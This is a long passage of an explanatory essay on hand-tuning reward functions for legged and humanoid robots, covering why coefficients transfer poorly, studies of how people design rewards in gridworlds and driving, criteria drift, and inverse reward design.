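The Go1 and G1 settings also share a joint-acceleration coefficient of −0.00000025, although one robot has four legs and the other is a humanoid.

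Some of these coefficients still work when copied to another robot because of their units. A vertical velocity of 0.1 m/s is about equally bad for most robots that walk at 1 m/s, so a coefficient of −2.0 can suit many of them. Torque coefficients transfer less well, and those in the table differ by a factor of 20. The penalty on command changes varies even more, from −0.001 for the Go1 to −0.05 for the G1 and −1.0 for Asimov.

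Engineers inherit conventions as well as numbers from the frameworks they build on. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adopts Isaac Lab's way of assembling a training setup from separate blocks for rewards, observations and events. Menlo built its training code on mjlab, according to its *Tutorial 1*, and took much of its reward from open-source humanoid projects.

A copied configuration file can also fail for no obvious reason. The user on NVIDIA's forum whose home-built robot dog flailed and fell had copied and adapted the Unitree A1's configuration. The reply in *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio* only directed the user to the project's GitHub page. Miller reports that the Isaac Lab team always answered quickly there. Miller also recommends asking colleagues and emailing papers' authors, and much of the missing detail spreads this way.

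CS 123 teaches the skill through practice. Students receive finished code for the reward terms, so the lab needs little or no programming, but the slides include a warning that it is very complicated. The class decides together which terms to try, then everyone tunes their own policy and puts it on the real robot. Students also run an ablation study, removing parts of their method to find out which ones mattered.

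### What a published table leaves out

A table of final coefficients often isn't enough to rebuild the reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed ten papers on autonomous driving, rather than robots, and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. They had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

The command scale is one missing number that changes what a coefficient does. The G1 settings multiply the policy's output by 0.25 to get a joint angle, while the legged_gym example multiplies it by 0.5. To move a joint by 0.1 radians, the first policy must change its output by 0.4 and the second by 0.2. Penalties on command changes usually square the change in output, so with the same coefficient, the same motion is penalized four times as much on the G1.

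The same parameter name can also mean different things, as with the ambiguous σ in the speed term of Zhong and colleagues. In LeggedGym-Ex, sigma is the divisor, 0.25, while Isaac Lab's H1 settings give the divisor's square root, 0.5. Someone who copies 0.25 from LeggedGym-Ex into Isaac Lab gets a much stricter tracking term.

The shape of a reward term also matters. Morgenstein usually uses exp(−e²), where e is the error, but prefers exp(−|e|) for body height. At an error of 0.1, the first loses 1% of its maximum and the second loses 9.5%, so the second keeps pushing the robot to remove small errors. Morgenstein warns that if every term had this sharp peak, the robot would jitter because it could never settle. Morgenstein found by trial and error which terms benefit from it, which a reader can't learn from a table that lists only "body height" and a coefficient.

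Menlo's documentation explains some of its choices, which is unusual. Asimov stands with its feet closer together than many humanoids, which makes it less stable sideways, so Menlo strengthened the penalties on body rotation. The permitted deviation is 0.5 for the knee but only 0.12 for the ankle's sideways roll, because the real ankle can't move far. An engineer with a different robot can use these reasons to decide which numbers to change. But the reward table lists two coefficients only as "curriculum", meaning that they change during training, and doesn't give their values.

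Even Menlo doesn't list the values that failed. Without them, a reader can't tell whether −5.0 for tilt was the best of ten attempts or a default that nobody changed, and a carefully tested value deserves more trust than a default. Menlo also omits the order in which the coefficients were tuned, so a later user may change one that three others were adjusted to fit.

### How much of the skill is tacit

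Tacit knowledge is what people can use but can't fully put into words. Miller compares learning to train robots with learning the piano, and Morgenstein's favourite rewards also came from practice. If most of the skill were tacit, manuals and code would be of limited use to a beginner, and a language model trained on text should do poorly at it.

The DHAV1 search is the best available test, and Claude made progress in it with public code and logs. An engineer could have learned most of Claude's steps, such as softening harsh penalties, from the rules above. Claude also checked whether a higher total reward meant better walking by dividing the tracking reward by its coefficient. The result was about 0.88 under both weak and strong tracking coefficients.

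Some of what looks like intuition may also be patience. Khandelwal and Gupta note that the agent readily ran experiments that each answered one narrow question, such as whether fewer simulated robots would prevent crashes. They suspect that people often put off such checks in favour of more intuitive reward tuning, as Miller admits doing. However, they did not have a human engineer tune the same robot for comparison.

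The test also left out the parts of the skill that are hardest to write down. A person pointed the agent to reference code, as an experienced colleague might have done, and the agent worked from logged numbers, so it never had to decide whether a gait looked right. Its success is good evidence that much of the diagnosis and bookkeeping can be written down, but little evidence either way about judging gaits by eye.

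Engineers may find it easier to show that judgement than to express it in coefficients. *MimicAgent* (2026) argues that producing an example motion is far easier than shaping a reward, for both people and language models. In its method, a language model writes code for rough paths of the body and feet, and the robot learns by following them. Policies trained on these rough paths worked on a real four-legged robot.

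In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose rules about how the robot's motion should unfold over time but leave the numbers blank. The method then sets the numbers from recorded expert motions and drops rules that the experts consistently break. The researchers tested this only in simulation. If it also works on hardware, that would suggest that text contains much of what engineers know about which terms to include, but that the right numbers are easier to get from examples of good movement.

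## Whether tuning brings the reward closer to what the engineer wants

A reward can be close to what an engineer wants in two senses. The policy trained with it may behave well, or the reward itself may rank possible behaviours as the engineer would. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, define an aligned reward by its ranking. Whichever of two outcomes people prefer must have the higher return, even when the outcomes are uncertain. Engineers who tune by hand check only the trained policy, so they can improve the robot's gait without improving the reward's ranking.

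### The case that it does

Engineers can't list in advance everything a robot might do wrong. Training reveals some of these mistakes, because it searches for the behaviour with the highest return and so tends to find unwanted behaviour that scores well. In the nine-run log, the engineer discovered that rewarding speed and low torque also rewards sliding along the ground. Once the engineer had penalized body contact and slip heavily enough, sliding no longer gave the highest return.

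This argument is close to a proof under ideal conditions. If the learner always finds the highest-reward policy, the engineer notices every fault, and the engineer's standard never changes, then any policy the engineer accepts is also the one with the highest reward. But only the top of the reward ranking is sure to be right. The behaviours below it could be in any order, and one of them can move to the top on a new robot or terrain.

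Booth and colleagues recorded 30 people designing a reward, and about half pointed out a specific error before making a change. One realized that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too strong, because the agent would incur it all the way back to the water.

### The case that it does not

An engineer keeps a reward when its policy looks right in the scenes they watched, under one simulator and one learning algorithm. A fault that doesn't show up there doesn't affect the decision, so the engineer doesn't tune the reward to fix it. Ordinary video wouldn't show, for example, that the robot arm pressed a patient with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. Tuning can also make an unwatched fault worse. When the engineer in the nine-run log raised the body-contact coefficient to 100, slip doubled, and the engineer knew this only because the log had a column for slip.

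Even after watching 50 rollouts without a fall, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the robot falls in fewer than about 6% of rollouts. Logs from thousands of simulated copies of the robot give a much better estimate of how often it falls, but they can't reveal a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

Published rewards for autonomous driving can still rank behaviors wrongly after tuning. Knox reports that seven of the nine tested gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. Suppose a car earns 1 for each stretch of road and loses 1 for a crash. If it crashes after four stretches, its return is 3, while the parked car's is 0. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. A policy that drives well rarely crashes, so watching it would not have exposed the problem.

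Ranking the outcomes correctly isn't enough either. In another of Knox's examples, arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A trip that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a crash has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Setting out has the higher expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. A walking reward likewise sets how much extra speed makes up for a fall, and few engineers would choose that amount deliberately by watching videos.

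### An hour with a four-number reward

Booth and colleagues tested trial-and-error reward design on a task simple enough that they could compute the right answer. Their 30 participants had all studied or used reinforcement learning. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 22 were doctoral or master's students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent ranked in the top ten.

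The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry-and-thirsty gridworld, in which a thirsty agent can't eat and the score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. In this version, the agent is hungry unless it has just eaten. Thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step and lasts until the agent drinks. Each episode has 200 steps.

Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. They could have copied the score, giving 1 for every fed step and 0 for every hungry one, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from that. But 97% added shaping (extra rewards or penalties intended to guide the agent).

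The food and water moved to random corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for all 12 placements. To check a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under it and compared that policy's score with the best possible score. They shrank the grid after the first 12 participants struggled.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water close together | Valid with food and water at opposite corners |
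|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

So 53% of the final rewards failed to encode the task. At least 11 of them were right in the easy layouts and wrong in the hardest, as one would expect if participants judged rewards by the layouts they saw. Four of the twelve layouts are diagonal, so a participant who trained only the required three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing one. Even those who saw one could have misread it, because an agent that hovers near the water may look as if it just needs more training.

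The study wasn't designed to measure whether the rewards improved during the hour, but its counts allow a rough comparison. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each, or about 123 in total, and 107 of these (87%) were valid in the easy layouts, compared with 83% of the final submissions. The counts may treat duplicates and discount factors differently, and they don't cover the hard layouts. Still, they give no sign that the final rewards were better than the ones participants had tried along the way. Participants who already had a valid reward typically kept editing it.

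Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

### Why the agent stays at the water

One participant, P23, submitted these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fed and not thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed but thirsty | 0.5 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.5 |
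| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step, or 100 over an episode, while scoring zero on the actual task. This happens even though the reward looks like a sensible judgement of how good each state is.

The agent will leave the water only if a trip to the food earns more than waiting. Assume it can't get thirsty while it keeps drinking. Each step of the walk to the food earns 0.5, the same as waiting, provided the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way. At the food, it eats for an average of ten steps before it gets thirsty. Each of the first nine steps earns 0.5 more than waiting, because the agent is fed and not thirsty. On the tenth it is fed but thirsty, which earns the same as waiting. It is then hungry and thirsty all the way back, and each step earns 0.55 less than waiting.

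| Compared with waiting at the water | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the meal | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Loss on the walk back | −1.65 | −4.95 |
| Net result of a successful trip | +2.85 | −0.45 |
| Chance of reaching the food before getting thirsty | 73% | 39% |

Three and nine steps are the shortest and longest distances in the smaller grid. At nine steps, most trips fail and even a successful one loses reward, so the best policy is to stay at the water. At three steps, trips are worthwhile even counting the failures. Booth and colleagues likewise found that P23's reward is valid when food and water are close and invalid when they are at opposite corners.

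During the session, P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted a reward function that gives a positive reward for that state.

Few participants thought this way. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, while 83% described ranking the states by how good they were and choosing numbers to match. Another participant, P25, ranked the states and gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these values is also to keep drinking.

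P25's values rank the states correctly, but they fail because the agent can stay in the second-best state indefinitely, which a ranking of single moments doesn't take into account. The values 1, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.05 keep the same order but make going for food clearly better, because a successful nine-step trip gains 8.9 compared with waiting and a failed one loses at most 0.3.

### What carries over to a walking robot

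A robot that stands still on slow commands to avoid movement penalties has the same problem as the agent at the water. The problem comes from adding up rewards over time, so it affects a humanoid as much as a gridworld agent. Robot engineers also risk seeing too few situations, although they usually watch many simulated copies at once rather than one agent in one layout.

The percentages don't apply to an engineer tuning a robot. The participants had an hour and an unfamiliar task, while an engineer may have days and a borrowed reward table. But the participants had to choose only four numbers, while the humanoid described at the start has 21 coefficients.

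The most important difference is that the gridworld has a known score. Booth and colleagues could compute whether a reward was valid because they knew what the agent was supposed to achieve. A gait has no such score, and they point out that their method would not readily apply where the score is hard to specify. So no one can say what share of published walking rewards are invalid in this sense.

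Engineers can still run a weaker check by looking for pairs of behaviours that the reward puts in the wrong order. Knox recommends this and calls it the most powerful method he knows of. For a walking robot, an engineer could record deliberately bad behaviours, such as standing, hopping or sliding, and calculate the return of each under the final coefficients. If any of them has a higher return than the accepted gait, the reward has an error, even if no training run has produced that behaviour yet. The check covers only the bad behaviours that someone thought to include.

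### What one learning algorithm hides

The argument for tuning assumed a learner that finds the best policy. Real learners don't, so an engineer who accepts a policy has approved a combination of reward and learner. To measure how much this matters, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 gridworld rewards by how well agents trained on each one performed, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. The rank correlation was only 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate.

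They also compared four algorithms on the 107 rewards from their participants. The correlation between the rewards' scores under any two algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to an average of about 139,000 fed steps over training with DDQN but only about 15,000 with A2C. These scores cover all of training, so they depend on how fast an agent learns as well as how good it becomes. A robot engineer cares mainly about the finished policy, and rankings based on that alone might agree better.

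Simulated robots show a similar effect. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (2019) compared PPO with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the policy network and moves towards those that score well. With rewards designed for reinforcement learning, PPO did well and the evolution strategy did badly. With rewards redesigned for the evolution strategy, the results reversed on every task except the humanoid. The humanoid gaits of Seo and colleagues were likewise good or unusable depending on whether the reward matched the algorithm.

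A laboratory that always uses PPO may never notice that some of its tuned coefficients compensate for the way PPO learns, because the reward works as long as the algorithm stays the same. Tuning those coefficients has moved the reward towards what works with PPO, which may differ from what the engineer wants. Similarly, a coefficient may compensate for a modelling error in the simulator, and that compensation no longer helps when the robot runs on hardware.

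### Measured distance from a reference reward

The most direct measurement of whether revision improves a reward comes from automated tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tracked how far rewards written by language models were from the benchmarks' own rewards. On its scale, 0 means two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On the manipulation tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds of revision. The distance clearly fell in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and clearly rose in ten.

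Most of the agreement was there in the first draft. Three of the four methods started at a distance of about 0.2 on those tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four tasks with simple running, hopping, swimming and reaching bodies, revision moved the rewards further away for two methods and made no difference for a third. The fourth method's rewards moved closer by 0.10, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards had been hardly better than random. Revision may therefore help only when the first rewards are poor.

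This is weaker evidence against hand tuning than it seems. The researchers measured distance only in situations that a competent policy reaches. If an engineer adds a penalty that stops a robot from sliding on its belly, the reward changes mostly in situations a competent walker never enters, so the measured distance would barely reflect the improvement. The benchmarks' rewards also don't fully match what people want, since some of them give high scores to gaits that human raters found unnatural.

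### Whether the engineer's standard holds still

Engineers may also change their minds about what they want while watching rollouts. If their standard shifts towards what the robot already does, the robot comes closer to meeting it without any improvement in the reward.

The clearest account of how people's criteria change as they judge outputs comes from work on language models, not robots. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which observed nine people grading outputs and writing criteria for automatic checks, calls this "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every name that the model extracted from a text to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most names. One participant gave some outputs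 bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades.

An engineer who first notices stiff arms in the tenth video has learned something about what they want, and adding a reward term can bring the reward closer to it. But an engineer who started out wanting no foot slip and now accepts a little may have learned that some slip is harmless or may just be tired of tuning, and the final reward looks the same either way.

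*iRULER* (2026) gives evidence for the helpful kind of change. Its participants wrote criteria for judging writing, found logical flaws in those criteria when they applied them to real samples, and sharpened them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) gives some reason for doubt. Some themes became less common in its participants' criteria after they saw outputs, possibly because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. The paper raises the question of how much of such drift is a real change of standard and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs shown.

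An experiment with a virtual dog shows that what people have just watched affects the feedback they give. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train the dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells, but the dog's behaviour was programmed in advance. In the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the forbidden cells, and the researchers compared how participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

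| What the dog had done before | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the forbidden cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Taken the legal detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest legal path | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step after bad behaviour and punish the identical step after better behaviour. An engineer who has watched robots fall all morning may likewise be pleased with a shuffle they would reject a week later. But the participants were teaching, and praising an improvement is a reasonable way to teach, which MacGlashan and colleagues recommend. The result therefore shows that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but the participants' idea of how the dog should behave may not have changed.

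Two robotics studies deal with changing preferences more directly. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), users first wrote traffic rules for a robot and then chose between examples of its behaviour. They could choose behaviour that broke their own rules, and the system used their choices to revise the specification. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot over repeated sessions. Participants often revised their first opinions about when to let the robot deal with other people, and their early behaviour didn't always match their later preferences.

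None of these people was tuning a gait, so it is unknown how far an engineer's standard moves in practice. Engineers can check their own standard by saving clips of earlier policies and later rating them again, unlabeled and mixed with new clips. If an old clip now gets a higher rating, the standard has dropped. A limit in physical units, such as 0.1 m/s of foot slip, makes any relaxation visible because someone has to change the number.

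### What to achieve and how to achieve it

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise using reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". According to Knox, they add that knowledge about how to behave belongs in the initial policy or the initial estimates of future reward. An engineer who continues training from an earlier policy does something similar. Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto break their own rule in the same book by adding an exploration bonus to one agent's reward.

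In Knox's simple example of what can go wrong, an agent in a gridworld should reach a goal as fast as possible. If it loses 1 per step until it arrives, its return is minus the time it took, which is what the designer cares about. If the designer instead tries to guide it by giving it 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for other steps, the agent can step away and back forever, and without discounting it earns more that way than by arriving.

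People seem to add such detail by habit. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked 15 people, most without training in AI, to write rewards for simple simulated robot tasks after watching a video of the desired behaviour. Of the 45 rewards they wrote, 36% were correct but had more non-zero numbers than necessary, and only 2% were correct and minimal. Another 9% were correct but also allowed other behaviour, and the rest were wrong. The participants never saw what a robot would do with their rewards, so the study covers only first drafts.

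Robot engineers can fairly answer the advice by saying that style and hardware safety are part of what they want. Fu and colleagues show what happens without them. They trained a simulated humanoid with eight seeds on a four-term reward: 1.25 times the forward speed, a bonus of 5 for keeping the body between 1 and 2 metres high, and penalties for missing a target height and for large commands. The robot walked at about 0.84 m/s, but in a low posture with locked knees. At that speed, walking earned 1.05 per step and staying up earned 5, so the posture made sense under the reward. The robot's joint acceleration was six times that under their own method, though the figure for their method comes from a single run.

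A gait like that satisfies an instruction to walk, but it would also wear out a real robot. Worn gears and injured patients are outcomes too, just like distance covered. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger search in automated tuning may widen the gap between a high score and natural behaviour unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. The reason it gives is that task descriptions usually leave out most of how a task should be done.

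The reply justifies only some of the terms in a walking reward. A torque penalty can protect the motors, but an engineer may add an air-time bonus only because the robot wouldn't otherwise learn to step. Knox recommends writing an aligned reward first and then adding shaping as a separate function. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once as the problem and once as an aid to learning. Potential-based terms, which Jeon and colleagues used on a humanoid, are one way to do this, but they note that most successful robot learning has used ordinary shaping terms instead. Knox found the same in driving, where none of eight papers with shaped rewards explained which part was the shaping.

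Keeping the aligned reward separate from the shaping would let an engineer see whether tuning helps. The aligned reward stays fixed while the shaping changes, so every policy is scored on the same scale. Knox suggests plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the aligned return falls, the robot is getting better at earning the shaping reward but worse at the task. Most walking rewards are a single sum, which can't show that difference.

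## What the final coefficients say about the engineer's intent

Much of a reward coefficient's value can come from things other than what the engineer wants, so a finished reward table isn't a reliable list of priorities. If speed tracking has a coefficient of 1.0 and torque has one of −0.00001, it doesn't follow that the engineer cares a great deal about speed and hardly at all about torque. Outsiders may read the table this way because it is often the only part of a tuning project they see.

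### Why a large coefficient does not mean a high priority

A coefficient's value depends partly on the units. Measuring torque in newton-centimetres instead of newton-metres would shrink the coefficient on squared torque by a factor of 10,000, even if the engineer cared just as much about protecting the motors.

A coefficient can also make up for other terms. In the earlier example of a robot that chooses only its speed, the engineer added a second penalty and then doubled the tracking coefficient to get the old speed back. Someone who saw only the final table might think the engineer cared twice as much about speed as before.

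The final coefficient also depends on where the search started. In the nine-run log, the engineer started the body-contact coefficient at 1 and multiplied it by 100 until the contact stopped, at 10,000. Starting at 3 with the same steps would probably have led to 30,000, or perhaps to 300.

Finally, many values of a coefficient can produce the same gait. In the earlier choice between a jerky gait, a smooth gait and standing still, the smooth gait had the highest total reward for any smoothness coefficient between about 0.12 and 11.8. An engineer who wanted that gait could have stopped tuning anywhere in this range, which spans a factor of almost 100.

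Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, call the ratio of two coefficients a trade-off point and note that it affects behaviour only as far as the environment allows. In their example, a software assistant can book one of four flights: $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. If the assistant minimizes the price plus a fixed charge per hour of flight, it books the $2 flight for any charge between $0.25 and $1.33. An engineer who accepts that booking has therefore approved every charge in that range equally.

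### Coefficients as exchange rates

A single coefficient means little, but two coefficients together with their formulas determine a rate at which the reward trades one quantity for another. Knox and colleagues calculate such rates for autonomous driving. They compare three outcomes: a completed trip, a car that stays parked, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. They then look for the probability p of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

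G(parked) = p · G(completed) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

In the earlier example, setting out has the higher return as long as the chance of a crash is below one in six, so p is 5/6, or five completed trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and the crash comes halfway, one crash every 55 kilometres is just acceptable under this reward.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published rewards and compared the results with rough estimates for human drivers. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

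Probably none of these researchers would accept such a car. The crash penalties may be low because an untrained car crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues discuss this defence and suggest a small initial penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves. If a paper reports only a small, fixed penalty, the reader can't tell whether the designers tolerated crashes or just needed the car to start driving.

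The same kind of calculation works for a walking robot. In this example, speed tracking earns exp(−e²/0.25) per step, where e is the speed error in metres per second, and the torque penalty is a coefficient times the sum of the squared torques. Twelve joints each exert 10 newton-metres, and the robot could reduce each torque to 9 by following its speed command less closely. The table shows how much additional speed error would cancel the gain from the smaller torque penalty, for two torque coefficients from published tables.

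| Speed error before the change | Torque coefficient 0.00001 | Torque coefficient 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 mm/s | 108 mm/s |
| 0.1 m/s | 2.9 mm/s | 49 mm/s |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.6 mm/s | 32 mm/s |

With a coefficient of 0.0002, reducing every torque by a tenth is worth walking 49 mm/s further from the commanded speed. The engineer can judge that trade without knowing anything about reward design. If they would refuse it, the coefficient doesn't match their preference, however good the trained gait looks.

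The first column also shows that a pair of coefficients doesn't set a single rate of trade-off between their two reward terms. The acceptable extra error falls from 24 to 1.6 mm/s as the robot gets further from its commanded velocity, because the tracking formula is flat near zero error and steeper further out. Few engineers who choose that formula do so because they think a first small error almost doesn't matter and the next one matters a lot.

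Even a constant rate can misrepresent what people want. Knox and colleagues consider a driving reward that gives a fixed reward for each kilometre of progress. It gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance, although most passengers would prefer the second taxi. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers can justify the rates on grounds outside the reward function. The US Department of Transportation already provides such a figure for fatal accidents, and valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A robotics company could similarly estimate what a worn gearbox or a fall costs. A foot-clearance term would be harder to price, because its only purpose is to help the robot learn to step.

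### Inverse reward design

If coefficients are unreliable as direct statements of intent, they may still be useful as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat its reward as an observation about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment where they tested them:

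P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ])

Here w̃ is the list of coefficients the designer wrote, and w* is the list that would express what the designer really wants. M is the training environment. φ contains the total of each measured quantity over a run, and E averages over the runs the robot makes when it maximizes w̃ in M. β describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the designer chooses at random, and at large β the designer almost always finds the best reward.

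The robot uses the formula in reverse:

1. It works out how it would behave in the training environment under the designed reward.
2. It takes a candidate for the true reward and scores that behaviour with it.
3. It compares this score with the scores of the behaviours that other possible designs would have produced. This gives the probability that a designer with these wishes would have written w̃.
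4. It multiplies that probability by how plausible the candidate was beforehand, repeats the calculation for all candidates and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The designed coefficients affect this calculation only through the behaviour they produce in training. Two reward tables that produce the same gait therefore give the same evidence about the engineer's intent, even if their numbers are very different. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this in one of their approximations, which treats the designed reward as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour.

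### A terrain absent from training

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station and receives a penalty of 1 for each metre it travels on concrete. The training course offers two routes, 10 metres of concrete or 6 metres of gravel. The engineer considers a penalty of 1 or 3 per metre of gravel and chooses 3, so the robot takes the concrete. The course has no mud, and the code gives mud the standard penalty of 1 per metre.

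The true penalty could be 1 or 3 for gravel and 1 or 4 for mud, and all four combinations are equally likely at first. If the true gravel penalty is 3, the concrete route scores −10 and the gravel route scores −18. With β = 0.5, the probability that the engineer writes 3 is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. If the true gravel penalty is 1, the gravel route scores −6, and the probability that the engineer writes 3 by mistake is 12%.

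| True cost of gravel | True cost of mud | Chance that the engineer writes 3 for gravel | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 45% |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 12% | 5% |

The robot now assigns a fairly high probability to one penalty for gravel, but both possible penalties for mud are still equally likely because neither training route crossed any mud.

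Later the robot has to choose between crossing 4 metres of mud and 12 metres of concrete. If it takes the written reward literally, the penalty is 4 for the mud and 12 for the concrete, so it crosses the mud. It makes the same choice if it uses the average of the two possible mud penalties, 2.5 per metre, because the total for the mud is still only 10. It avoids the mud only if it plans for the worst case, in which the penalty for crossing is 16.

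If the mud is harmless, though, the cautious robot has lost 8 more than necessary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning this way would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a key part of any solution.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea in a gridworld with dirt, grass and a target. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered about 5% of the test maps. A robot that took its reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning mostly avoided it. This also worked when the designer had forgotten lava entirely and the robot had no direct measurement of it, only 50 raw sensor values whose pattern differed between terrains. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes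 mistook lava for the target, which hurt the literal robot, and inverse reward design had to explain behaviour planned on the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the sensor values.

No people took part in the experiment, and the designed rewards were either random or fixed in advance. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. If that is false, the robot can become confident in a wrong answer.

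### An engineer who keeps only the last run

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trace the method's central assumption to trial and error. They reason that designers keep checking what a reward does in training, so the final one probably works there. That describes hand tuning well, but the formula compares the chosen reward with every other reward the engineer could have written. An engineer usually starts from a borrowed table, tries a few dozen settings and stops at the first acceptable gait. A low β can represent some of this carelessness, but not a habit such as giving a positive reward to every state that seems tolerable, as some participants did in the gridworld study. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such systematic errors as future work.

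The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because the robot must compute how it would have behaved under each alternative. A planner can do this in a small gridworld. For a humanoid with 21 coefficients, each alternative would require a training run whose outcome depends on the seed.

The most important information missing from the final coefficients is probably what the rejected runs showed. In the nine-run log, the engineer rejected a slip coefficient of 100 for too much slip (velocity reward 0.96, slip 0.17 m/s) and one of 10,000 for too little speed (velocity reward 0.78, slip 0.05 m/s), then accepted 1,000 (velocity reward 0.92, slip 0.09 m/s).

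Two rejected runs and a short comment on each give a better estimate of what this engineer wanted than the final coefficients do. If the engineer's satisfaction is the velocity reward minus k times the slip, and nothing else about the three gaits mattered, then preferring the third gait to the first means that k is above 0.5, and preferring it to the second means that k is below 3.5. Dividing the final slip coefficient of 1,000 by the speed coefficient of 0.3 would instead suggest a k of about 3,300. The code presumably rescales the penalties, so that figure shouldn't be taken literally, but a reader of the final table would have nothing else to go on.

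*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for learning preferences that tuning leaves out. In its example, Alice tunes a flight-booking program until it picks the right flight. She never penalizes overnight flights, because the program never wrongly picked one during tuning, and later it books one. The final reward contains no evidence about her view of overnight flights. The method therefore has her choose between a few rewards that each lead to a different imperfect booking, such as a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one. Her choice shows how much she dislikes flying at night.

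In tests with simulated designers on flight booking and grid navigation, choosing among a small set of rewards several times led to better decisions in new environments than choosing once from the full set. The improvement appeared after as few as five questions. The method still can't infer a coefficient for anything absent from the training environment, so no number of questions about the training course would help in the mud example.

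### Designing a reward for each environment separately

Engineers can get more evidence by tuning in several environments, but a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. It then uses the formula above to find the true rewards that would best explain all the separate ones, and the robot plans with the average of those true rewards.

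In their first experiment, 30 people recruited online used sliders to tune rewards for five grid maps. In the second, 60 people tuned four coefficients for a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. The researchers showed participants the desired path, then measured regret in new environments. Regret is the true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour.

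Across the two experiments, separate design took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret. Participants also found it much easier, giving it an average rating of 5.5 in the grid experiment, compared with 2.4 for writing one reward for all five maps. Some of the lower regret could have come from the inference rather than the separate rewards, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the same inference to the single reward. Separate design still had significantly lower regret.

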